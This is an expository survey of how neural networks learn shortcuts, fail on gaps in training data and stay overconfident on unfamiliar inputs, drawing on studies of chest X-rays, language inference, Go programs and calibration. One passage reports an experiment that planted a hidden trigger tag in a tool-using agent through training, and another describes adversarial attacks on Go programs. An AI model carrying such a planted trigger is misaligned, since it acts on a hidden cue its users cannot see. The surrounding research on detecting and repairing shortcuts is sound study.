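A network may rely on a cue that is less predictive than the intended feature if the cue is simpler to compute. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested this with artificial data containing one simple feature and many complex ones. A single threshold on the simple feature gave the right label 95% of the time. On each complex feature, the two classes alternated in seven bands, so a network that learned the six thresholds between them could label every example correctly.

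The networks scored about 95% on new data. To find out which features they used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values among the examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to 50%, while shuffling all the complex ones made no difference. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% when the simple one was absent. In an image version, each picture had a handwritten digit above a vehicle, either a 0 above a car or a 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could classify the vehicles alone with 95.4% accuracy.

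Part of the reason is that learning slows once a model predicts well. In the most common form of training, each example pushes on the model in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives the right label. In the earlier example, an untrained model has p = 0.5, and the average push towards the intended feature is

0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4

The subtraction accounts for examples on which the feature is wrong, which push the other way. Once the model follows the cue with 95% confidence, the average of 1 − p is 0.095 and the push falls to 0.076, about a fifth of its original strength. If the cue is always right, the push shrinks towards zero.

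A fifth of the push might still be enough to learn the more complex feature eventually. But the networks in Shah and colleagues' experiment got more than 98% of their training examples right, and the simple feature accounts for only 95%, so they had presumably memorised many of the exceptions. That would have removed most of the remaining push.

Relying on one feature also makes errors harder to notice. A model that weighed both features correctly would report 99% confidence when they agree and 68% when they disagree. After the cue reverses, the features disagree in 86% of cases, so the user would see confidence drop. A model that uses only the cue still reports 95% confidence but is right 5% of the time.

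These experiments used data designed to contain one very simple feature, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their conclusions hold more widely. Morwani, Batra and colleagues later defined the bias rigorously in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), but established it only for networks with a single hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can also reduce accuracy on some groups even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because one group's examples are more complex for the model than another's.

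### Chest X-rays

The best-known medical case comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*. They trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on X-rays from both sources and from Indiana. The three sources provided 158,323 images in total. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

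They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images had these results:

| Tested on | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 reflects an inflated combined score rather than poor transfer, since the network did about as well in Indiana as at Mount Sinai alone. On a mix of images from different hospitals, a model can score well by working out which hospital each image comes from, but this doesn't help when all the images come from one place. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at any of them, had an AUC of 0.861.

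Another network, trained to identify the hospital each image came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right. Covering the token would not have hidden the source, because most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

This showed that the images contained information about their source, but not that the pneumonia networks used it. Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between the two sources. When 5% of the images from each source showed pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on images from those sources and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on images from those sources and fell to 0.641 on images from Indiana. This is good evidence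 that the networks used the shortcut, but the size of the harm is uncertain. Only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two Indiana results overlap.

Other chest X-ray models have used different cues. Janizek and Erion (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, improved a model's results at outside hospitals by training it to ignore whether the X-rays passed through the patient from the front or the back. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that recent COVID-19 models relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. They warned that good results at another hospital don't rule this out, presumably because the same shortcut may work there.

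Shortcuts are not inevitable in this field. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found that sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in one public COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three curated by medical professionals. In *CheXternal*, Rajpurkar (2021) tested eight chest X-ray models on external images, and none did significantly worse than radiologists. Still, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason for the lack of clinically viable models early in the pandemic. A model can also do badly at a new hospital because it has seen too few patients like those there.

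### Word overlap

In natural language inference, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, as "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor". In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models got such pairs right by checking whether every word of the second sentence also occurred in the first. In MNLI, a standard training set, this shortcut gave the right answer in 2,158 of the cases where it applied (89%) and the wrong answer in 261. About half of the exceptions had a negation in only the first sentence, so a model could handle those with a second shortcut.

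McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS, in which word overlap is a misleading cue half the time. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, scored 84.1% on MNLI's own test after training on MNLI. On HANS, it nearly always said that the second sentence followed from the first. It always said so for pairs like "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", where the second doesn't follow. Guessing on HANS would have given 50%. Linguists averaged 97% on a sample of HANS, and paid online workers averaged 76%. The workers did about equally well whether or not the second sentence followed, so word overlap doesn't seem to explain their errors.

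Adding 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training data, an increase of about 8%, largely fixed the problem without lowering BERT's score on MNLI. The fix didn't always extend to sentence types missing from the added examples. In one test, BERT rejected every valid inference from a passive sentence, perhaps because the passive examples in the added data were all invalid inferences and BERT had learned a new shortcut from them in place of the old one.

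### Equal scores, different models

If a cue and the intended feature both give the right label 95% of the time, the test score can't show which one a model uses, and small chance differences in training may determine which it learns. Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the data and the test don't determine which of several equally accurate models training will produce, even though those models behave differently in use. The tumour detectors in the previous section are a likely example, since they scored alike at the original hospitals but very differently at a new one.

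McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which networks of different designs learned to turn statements into questions. All the designs passed the ordinary test but failed in different ways on sentences that required the correct grammatical rule. They add that two networks of the same design can also behave differently if they start from different random weights. A larger test set from the same source would not help a developer choose between such models, because it would only measure their equal scores more precisely.

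### Shortcuts in recent language models

*Simulating Human-Like Learning Dynamics with LLM-Empowered Agents* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Yuan and colleagues, which found that large language models still relied on the shortcuts that HANS tests, namely word overlap and two related cues. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites a similar result in arithmetic from de Leeuw and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that models given unfamiliar symbols fell back on the meanings they had already learned.

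*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports a more direct experiment, which planted a shortcut in an agent that could search the web or run code. The agent was trained by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earn a reward. Some of its factual training questions, for which searching is useful, carried a tag resembling an entry in a web index. When the tag later appeared on mathematics problems, the agent made many needless searches. The paper's measure of extra searches rose by 19.9 on one set of problems and by 39.2 on another.

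The reverse experiment mostly failed. Attaching tags that suggested code to mathematics problems in training changed the corresponding measure for code by less than 1 on one set of factual questions and by at most 3.8 on another. The difference may arise because the agent had improved steadily at factual questions during training but hardly at all at mathematics, and training can only reinforce a cue that accompanies success. The result also suggests that a model doesn't always learn to use a cue in its training data as a shortcut.

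*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) proposes testing reasoning models for shortcuts by removing a hint from the prompt. If a right answer then becomes wrong, the written reasoning counts as a shortcut, however plausible it looks. The change shows that the answer depended on the hint, but not that the model could have solved the problem without it, so the test may also count problems that were too hard for the model to solve unaided.

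*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) examined small arithmetic problems of the form (a − b) × c, which the model should solve by subtracting first and then multiplying. When c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever the subtraction gives. Models skipped the subtraction more often when c was 0 or another value that let them guess the answer without it. The guess is always right when c is 0, but only sometimes right for some of the other values.

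### Retraining the last layer

A model that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the intended feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed this with Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training images. When they trained a network on images where the background always matched, it was 38.4% accurate on its worst combination of bird and background. The same network was 94% accurate on birds against plain grey, about the same as a network trained on grey backgrounds.

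The last layer of such a network adds up the features that the earlier layers have computed, each multiplied by a weight. Suppose that the score for "waterbird" is

3 × background + 2 × bird

where each feature is +1 for water and −1 for land. A waterbird on land scores −3 + 2 = −1, so the network calls it a landbird, although it has recognised the bird correctly. Setting the first weight to zero corrects the answer.

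Kirichenko and colleagues train a network as usual, discard its last layer and fit a new one on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from every group, such as waterbirds on land. They don't change the earlier layers, so the refitting takes minutes. The table shows accuracy on the worst group and on average, before and after refitting.

| Task | Shortcut | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
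| Type of bird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Blond hair or not | Sex | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| Language inference (MNLI) | Negation | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | Mention of a social group | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

The average falls because it weights each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually works. The smaller gains on the two text tasks suggest that the last layer was only part of the problem there.

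This result qualifies Shah and colleagues' finding but does not contradict it. In their image experiment, the digit matched the vehicle in every training picture. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that when the digit matched in only 99% or 95% of pictures, a new last layer could recover the vehicle almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone. When the digit always matched, the new layer could not fully recover the vehicle, though it did much better when an item of clothing or another digit took the vehicle's place. A few exceptions in the training data therefore seem to be enough for a network to learn the intended feature, even if its answers rarely depend on it.

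Retraining only the last layer requires someone to know what the shortcut is and collect balanced examples, which is difficult for something like a faint trace of a hospital's scanner. It also can't supply features that the earlier layers lack. When shape and texture indicated different objects, a standard ImageNet network chose the shape 21% of the time. Fitting a new last layer on images without their original textures raised this to 34%, but training the whole network on such images raised it to 81%.

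Later work has removed some of these limits. Kirichenko and colleagues report that Qiu and colleagues (2023) avoided the need for balanced data by giving extra weight to held-out examples the model got wrong. Izmailov and colleagues (2022) found that ordinary training produces features about as good as those from methods designed to resist shortcuts. On medical images, however, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that refitting could improve performance on the worst group, but the model remained susceptible to shortcuts.

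### Shortcuts in hand-written rules

People can also write shortcuts into the rules of an expert system. The rule "If the image comes from Mount Sinai, suspect pneumonia" was enough for an AUC of 0.861. A doctor would be unlikely to write that rule, because she knows that the hospital's name is not a sign of disease. But she might write that a certain wound infection usually comes from a certain bacterium, when this is true only on her own ward. That rule would fail at another hospital for the same reason that a network trained on her patients would.

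Engineers can read such a rule, so they can question it more easily than a weight in a network. But they can't tell from the rule which patients its author had in mind, so a reviewer from the same ward might see nothing wrong with it.

Zech and colleagues wrote a rule of this kind themselves to label hernias in the Mount Sinai images. Most of their labels came from a program that had learned to read radiologists' reports, but too few reports mentioned hernias to train it for that condition. They instead labelled an image as showing a hernia if the word "hernia" appeared in its report. Taken literally, the rule also gives that label to an image whose report says "no hernia".

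## Gaps in coverage, and how to tell them from shortcuts

A model can also fail without relying on a misleading cue, because its training data contained little or nothing like the current case. A chest X-ray model trained on very few X-rays of children may misread a child's X-ray even if it has learned to use the lungs and ignore the hospital's markings. This is a coverage gap, a region of inputs or skills for which training data (or, in an expert system, rules) are missing or very sparse. Coverage gaps and shortcuts both lower accuracy on inputs unlike the training data, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show which is responsible.

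### Why rare cases fail first

Most collections of data are long-tailed, which means that a few kinds of case are very common and a great many are rare. If one kind makes up a share p of the source, a training set of n examples contains np of them on average, and none at all with probability

(1 − p)^n

A model's training data can include many examples of each feature of a case but none that combine them all. Suppose that 1% of patients have a certain disease, 1% have a curved spine and 1% have their X-ray taken on an old machine, all independently. A million X-rays will include about 10,000 examples of each, but on average only one patient with all three, and there is a 37% chance of having none. Difficulty is also long-tailed. Rameshkumar and colleagues found that most problems in real networks of facts and collections of proofs were within the range that reasoning models handle, but the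 hardest ones were not.

### Rare facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured the effect on factual questions. For each question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000. Accuracy rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents.

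People who could see the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues also tested the effect of missing documents more directly. They trained a smaller model on a large collection of web pages, then trained another after deleting every relevant document for a sample of the questions. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and both models did badly on questions that originally had few. This is good evidence that the missing documents caused the errors.

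Giving a model the Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer greatly raised its accuracy, especially on rare facts. The models could use the information when they had it, so they lacked the facts rather than the ability to answer.

More web text would probably not fill these gaps, because different collections tend to lack the same facts. When Kandpal and colleagues ranked questions by how many relevant documents each had, the rankings from five collections correlated with one another at 0.87 to 0.97. Larger models did better, but extending the trend suggested that a model would need over 10^18 parameters, about six million times as many as BLOOM, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. The paper's introduction gives a figure a thousand times smaller, which shows that such a long extrapolation is unreliable.

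These models are from 2022 or earlier. Many chatbots can now search the web, so they need to store fewer rare facts, but search doesn't remove the problem completely. The simple search method that Kandpal and colleagues tested was slightly worse at finding text about rarer facts.

### Rare versions of a common task

A skill can also have gaps. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took 11 tasks that language models did well and changed one usual condition in each while keeping the method the same. One task was adding two-digit numbers in bases other than ten. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and "10" means nine, so 35 + 46 is 82 instead of 81.

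The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4 (2023) with step-by-step reasoning, first with no worked examples in the prompt and then with 16. The last column shows how often it correctly gave the next number in that base, a simple check that it had understood the instruction.

| Base | No examples | 16 examples | Next number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2% | 99.9% | 98% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 88.4% | 90% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.9% | 100% |
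| 11 | 56.5% | 86.9% | 91% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 88.7% | 100% |

Without examples, GPT-4 did worst in bases 9 and 11, even though they are the closest to ten. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing. How often people write about a base therefore seems to matter more than how close it is to ten. On guitar chords, both popularity and similarity mattered. GPT-4 did best with a popular alternative tuning, and its accuracy with the others mostly fell the more they differed from standard tuning.

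GPT-4 also did worse on an unusual version of chess in which the knights and bishops swap starting positions. It correctly judged whether a four-move opening was legal 88% of the time under the normal rules but only 54% of the time in this version, barely better than guessing, even though it could always identify where those pieces started.

Wu and colleagues don't conclude that the models only recite. On most tasks the models did better than chance under the unusual conditions, and the 16 examples closed most of the gap in arithmetic. The comparison may also be slightly unfair, since base 11 needs an extra digit.

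Later results are mixed. De Leeuw and colleagues' 2025 finding on unfamiliar symbols in arithmetic suggests that the problem persisted after GPT-4, but Golikov and colleagues' scrambling of competition problems barely affected the performance of GPT-5.4, a 2026 model. Scrambling text is a different test from changing a number base, so the second result is only indirect evidence that the gap has narrowed in the strongest models.

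### Models trained with known gaps

Outsiders can't list what is missing from a commercial model's training data. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training small models from scratch on artificial data. Each problem consisted of a string of letters and two commands. One command moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. The models learned to write out the intermediate string before the answer.

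On problems like those in training, the models got every step and the answer right 100% of the time. When training included three of the four possible pairs of commands, accuracy on the remaining pair was 0.01%. When every training string had four letters, accuracy was zero on strings of three or five letters.

When the models made errors, they repeated patterns from their training data. One model had learned only to shift letters along the alphabet and then move the first letter. When told to shift twice, it shifted once and then moved the first letter anyway. Another model returned four letters when given five. Zhao and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They also found that models quickly learned unseen commands from just 0.015% new data.

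Some of these tests were impossible to pass. If a command never appeared in the training data, a model had no way to learn what it does, so a score of zero is not evidence about reasoning. The same is true of tests on the letters N to Z after training on A to M. The missing pair is a fairer test, because the training data included both commands, and the models failed it too. The length test falls between these. Training only on four-letter strings provides no evidence for "keep every letter" over "write four letters", and models did better when Zhao and colleagues arranged the training text so that lengths varied.

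It is less clear whether the results apply to large models. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned (trained further) two existing language models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, on the letter problems. Accuracy on the missing pair was 8.5% for Llama and 0.01% for Qwen. After training on problems with two commands, neither model solved more than 0.3% of problems with one or three.

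This answers the objection that only tiny models fail, but not the objection that the training was unusually narrow. After thousands of rounds of training on one format, a model can start applying that format everywhere, whatever it knew before. In ordinary use, someone would also explain in words what a new command does.

GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3's unpublished games in 2026 counts against a strong version of the claim, unless its training included many similar games. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure how far a question is from a commercial model's training data, so their results can't rule out that possibility. They do show how a model behaves when it has only a narrow set of examples to draw on.

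### Tests that separate the two mechanisms

Suppose that an X-ray model misses pneumonia in children. It may have seen too few children. Or it may rely on a marker that technicians place on bedside X-rays of very ill adults, and which children's X-rays rarely have. Developers can distinguish these explanations by changing one thing at a time:

| Test | If the model relies on the marker | If it has seen too few children |
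|---|---|---|
| Add or erase the marker on an image | The diagnosis follows the marker | The diagnosis stays the same |
| Retrain with extra adults for whom the marker is unrelated to pneumonia | Accuracy on children improves | Little changes |
| Retrain with extra children for whom the marker still indicates pneumonia | Little changes | Accuracy on children improves |
| Sort the errors | Missed cases without the marker, false alarms with it | Errors unrelated to the marker |

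The two retraining sets should be the same size, and each must correct only one problem, either the gap or the shortcut. Ordinary X-rays of children would both fill the gap and weaken the link between marker and disease, so an improvement would not show which problem had caused the errors.

Systematic errors are weak evidence of a shortcut, because gaps in coverage can cause them too. Zhao and colleagues created such gaps deliberately, and the models made systematic errors because a network without a suitable pattern tends to use the nearest one it has. The direction of the errors is more informative when the tester suspects a particular rule. For example, a model that keeps answering 81 to 35 + 46 in base 9 is adding in base ten, while one that answers 72, 83 and 92 on different attempts has probably had too little practice with carrying in base 9.

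### Superhuman Go programs

Go is a harder case because researchers still disagree about why Go programs fail, even though they know the rules, can generate unlimited data and can retrain the programs. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat KataGo. That program won over 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, and 72% when KataGo used 10 million steps of search per move.

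The attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring when KataGo does not respond to the danger in time. Human experts have learned to do this without a computer's help, and it works against several other Go programs.

A coverage gap is a plausible explanation, because KataGo learned by playing against itself and would rarely have seen positions that neither side had reason to create. KataGo's developer suggested something closer to a shortcut. On this view, the network's convolutional design combines information from neighbouring points, so the network estimates whether a group is safe by a local method that works for ordinary groups but fails for large ones.

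Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the second explanation in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program played at a professional level but lost 78% of its games to an attacker adapted to it, so convolution was not the cause. But a transformer can also learn a local method, so this result doesn't rule out a shortcut.

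Retraining protected KataGo against known attacks but not against new ones. From December 2022, its developer started a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker, but Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network. The developer then added positions from that attack, and another attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even when that network searched very deeply.

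Tseng and colleagues then ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns improving. The final defender usually beat the attackers from all earlier rounds. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute, won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 steps per move, and 4% when it searched 4,096. All these attacks used rings, varying the ring's size or the stones inside and around it. People find these versions about equally easy to defend against.

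The recovery looks as if retraining filled a gap piece by piece. If the new examples had replaced a faulty method of judging groups, the defence should have extended to other rings. But KataGo overrates the safety of the ring each time, as it would if it used a local shortcut. The two explanations are compatible, since KataGo may have kept its local method and learned exceptions for the rings it had seen.

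The win rates can't settle this, because each attacker searches for whatever weakness remains. They show that a determined opponent can find unprotected rings, but not how many there are. Measuring how far the defence extends would require a random sample of new ring positions that no attacker had chosen. The December 2023 network also has a weakness that doesn't involve rings. At 512 steps of search, another attacker won 91% of games against it by getting it to give away two stones for no reason.

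### Where the distinction blurs

A shortcut persists only where counterexamples are missing or rare. If KataGo had often lost rings of stones while playing itself, its method of judging them would have made it lose games, and training would have corrected the method. In this sense, every shortcut depends on a gap in coverage of the cases where the cue and the right answer disagree.

A model can have a gap in coverage without having learned a shortcut. For example, it may never have read where an obscure Italian poet was born, and have no cue pointing to the wrong city. It will usually answer anyway, perhaps with Florence, because many texts about Italian poets mention it. To a user, this error looks the same as one caused by a shortcut.

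The distinction still matters for repairs because it affects how many new examples a developer needs. A counterexample to a shortcut can help wherever the cue occurs. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, exceptions in 1% of the training pictures were enough for a network to learn the intended feature, even if the network needed a new last layer to use that feature. Facts don't transfer like this, since documents about Dante's birthplace don't reveal another poet's. The Go programs needed new examples for each version of the ring, although a person would treat them as one lesson.

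### Which mechanism the knowledge cliff resembles

MYCIN's advice on cholera was wrong because of a coverage gap. It had no rule about replacing lost fluids, and adding one would have fixed only that case, just as adding a missing fact would. MYCIN also treated "kills the bacteria" as a substitute for "saves the patient", which was reliable for the infections it was designed for. This could be called a shortcut, but MYCIN had no way to represent the patient's survival and so could not have used it instead, whereas the networks that relied on a bird's background had often learned to recognise the bird as well.

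Expert systems and language models differ mainly in how their coverage ends. A rule is either present or absent, so an expert system can go from good advice to bad in a single step. A language model's coverage of facts usually thins out, which is why BLOOM's accuracy declined gradually as relevant documents became rarer. But when Zhao and colleagues trained models only on four-letter strings, accuracy fell from 100% to zero when one letter was added. How suddenly a neural network fails therefore depends partly on how abruptly its training data ends.

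## Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs

An image classifier's confidence only compares its answer with the other answers on its list, so it can fail to warn the user when a case falls into a gap in the model's training. A network trained on handwritten digits outputs a digit even when given a letter. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, found that such a network's confidence averaged 82% on letters, compared with 99% on digits.

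### Why a classifier cannot answer "none of these"

A classifier computes a score f for each of its K classes. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = e^(f_k) / (e^(f_1) + … + e^(f_K))

These always add up to 1, so the top class of a ten-class network gets at least 10%. An input unlike any of the classes ought to get ten equal scores, but ordinary training contains no such inputs and does nothing to make their scores equal. (A language model can at least write "I don't know"; the next section asks whether it does so at the right times.)

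Hein and colleagues proved that the scores of many networks become very unequal far from the training data. Their proof covers networks built from ReLUs, units that leave a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input.

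Multiplying all the values of any input by a larger and larger number moves the input outward in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave one and return to it later. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the gap between the top two scores grows at a constant rate, unless both have the same slope, which is very unlikely.

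With two classes, a classifier's confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the difference between the two class scores. If the gap grows by 0.5 per unit of distance from the decision boundary, confidence is 73% at distance 2 and 99% at distance 10, even though the more distant input is no better an example of the class. Dividing all the scores by two would only move the 99% point to distance 20, and a rule that rejects low-confidence answers would still accept the distant input.

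The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, which pixel values can't, but the problem also occurs within the valid range. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until ordinary networks were 99.9% confident about it, then brought the pixel values back into range. The networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of these images.

A radial basis function network, by contrast, becomes less confident far from its training data, because each training example's contribution to the scores shrinks rapidly with distance. If the gap between two classes' scores is 5e^(−d²), where d is the distance, confidence falls from 99% at distance 0 to 86% at distance 1 and 52% at distance 2. Hein and colleagues called giving ordinary neural networks this property an important open problem. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative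 Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding an extra class, in effect "none of these", whose score dominates the others far from the training data. However, an input can be unfamiliar without being far away in this sense. For a model trained on adults' chest X-rays, a child's is unfamiliar but has much the same range of pixel values.

### Calibration error

Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of similar confidence, with each bin B weighted by its share of the n answers:

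ECE = Σ (|B| / n) × |accuracy(B) − confidence(B)|

Here is an example with 100 answers:

| Answers in bin | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 55% | 5 points | 1 point |
| 30 | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 3 points |
| 50 | 96% | 84% | 12 points | 6 points |

The weighted gaps add up to a calibration error of 10 percentage points.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the networks of the time were overconfident. On photographs in 100 categories, a 110-layer network had a calibration error of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for a small network with a 1990s design. They suggested that once a large network gets nearly all its training examples right, training can still lower its loss by making it more confident.

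Guo and colleagues' remedy was temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one number chosen to fit a set of held-out examples. It reduced the large network's calibration error to 1.3% without changing any of its answers. With two classes, it also leaves the ranking of answers by confidence unchanged, so it improves calibration but not discrimination. They assumed that later cases would come from the same distribution as the held-out examples.

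Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, dropped that assumption. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. Calibration got worse as the distortion increased, with every method they tested. Temperature scaling worked well for mild distortions but much less well for strong ones. Averaging the outputs of several networks, each trained from different random starting weights, worked best overall, and five networks were enough to get most of the benefit.

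Some later image models are less prone to overconfidence. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that vision transformers were among the best-calibrated image models on both familiar and shifted data. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three newer designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on familiar photographs. On ImageNet-V2, a re-creation of the ImageNet test set, their calibration error fell by 2 to 4 points, while that of older designs rose by 2 to 5.

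This doesn't mean that the newer networks recognise unfamiliar images. Suppose a network is 86% accurate with an average confidence of 77%, and a shift lowers these to 76% and 73%. The gap shrinks from nine points to three, even though confidence fell much less than accuracy. The initial underconfidence kept the network from becoming overconfident, and recalibration on familiar data removes that protection. After temperature scaling, EVA's calibration error under the strongest distortions was 3.4 points higher than with no adjustment.

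Hekler and colleagues also found that results from web photographs transferred poorly to medicine. On four sets of medical images, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, whatever their generation. Temperature scaling still fails under some shifts. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), models pretrained on satellite images had an average calibration error under simulated cloud of 40.0% before temperature scaling and 40.3% after. These results come from training only a small classifier on top of each network, so retraining the whole network might give a different result.

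### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is meant to identify unfamiliar inputs so that the system can reject them or pass them to a person. The simplest detector rejects any answer whose confidence is below a threshold. Hein and colleagues tested this on a network trained to recognise ten kinds of object, such as dogs and trucks. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepted when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The last column is for a network they had also trained to have low confidence on noise.

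| Foreign images | Average confidence | Accepted | Accepted after training on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 80% | 78% | 12% |
| Objects from 100 other categories | 76% | 72% | 71% |
| Classrooms | 74% | 67% | 68% |
| Random noise | 83% | 82% | 0% |

The extra training worked on noise and helped a lot with house numbers, but it made almost no difference on the other two sets. In practice, though, photographs of unlisted objects are probably a more common problem than random noise.

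Another detector compares the features the network computes for a new input with those of its training examples, and rejects the input if they are far apart. This can catch a confident answer to a strange input, but it relies on features the network learned for its original task. If a network recognises cows by the grass around them, a sheep in a pasture may have almost the same features as a cow, and the detector will accept it.

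Density models can also fail to detect unfamiliar images, even though they estimate how likely each image is under the training distribution. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that density models trained on photographs of objects such as dogs, trucks and horses assigned higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to photographs of those objects. A detector that rejected unlikely images would therefore tend to reject the familiar objects before the house numbers.

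Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, offered the explanation that an image can have a very high likelihood and still be unlike anything the source normally produces. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But so many sequences have about 60 heads that nearly every real run is one of them, and anyone who saw 100 heads would suspect a different coin. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that foreign data receive high likelihoods particularly when they are "simpler" than the training data.

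Nalisnick and colleagues therefore proposed rejecting inputs whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. This caught the foreign images in several of the difficult cases, but an unfamiliar input can still have a likelihood in the normal range. Sixty heads followed by forty tails is exactly as likely as a typical sequence of tosses, so it would pass the test, though few people would believe it came from tossing a fair coin.

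Fang, Li and Liu (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that in some settings no method can reliably learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. The difficulty is that the training data contain none. Suppose that a sensor's normal readings lie between 0 and 10 but are rarely above 9. If faulty readings cluster around 9.5, a detector should reject everything above 9. If they cluster around 20, it should accept readings up to 10. The training data are identical in both cases, so a detector can't learn from them which rule is better.

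Fang and colleagues also identified conditions under which detection is learnable. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) showed that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker standard, which allows the number of examples needed to vary from problem to problem. So the theory doesn't rule out useful detectors, but a developer has to assume something about what the unfamiliar inputs will be like.

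### Abstention

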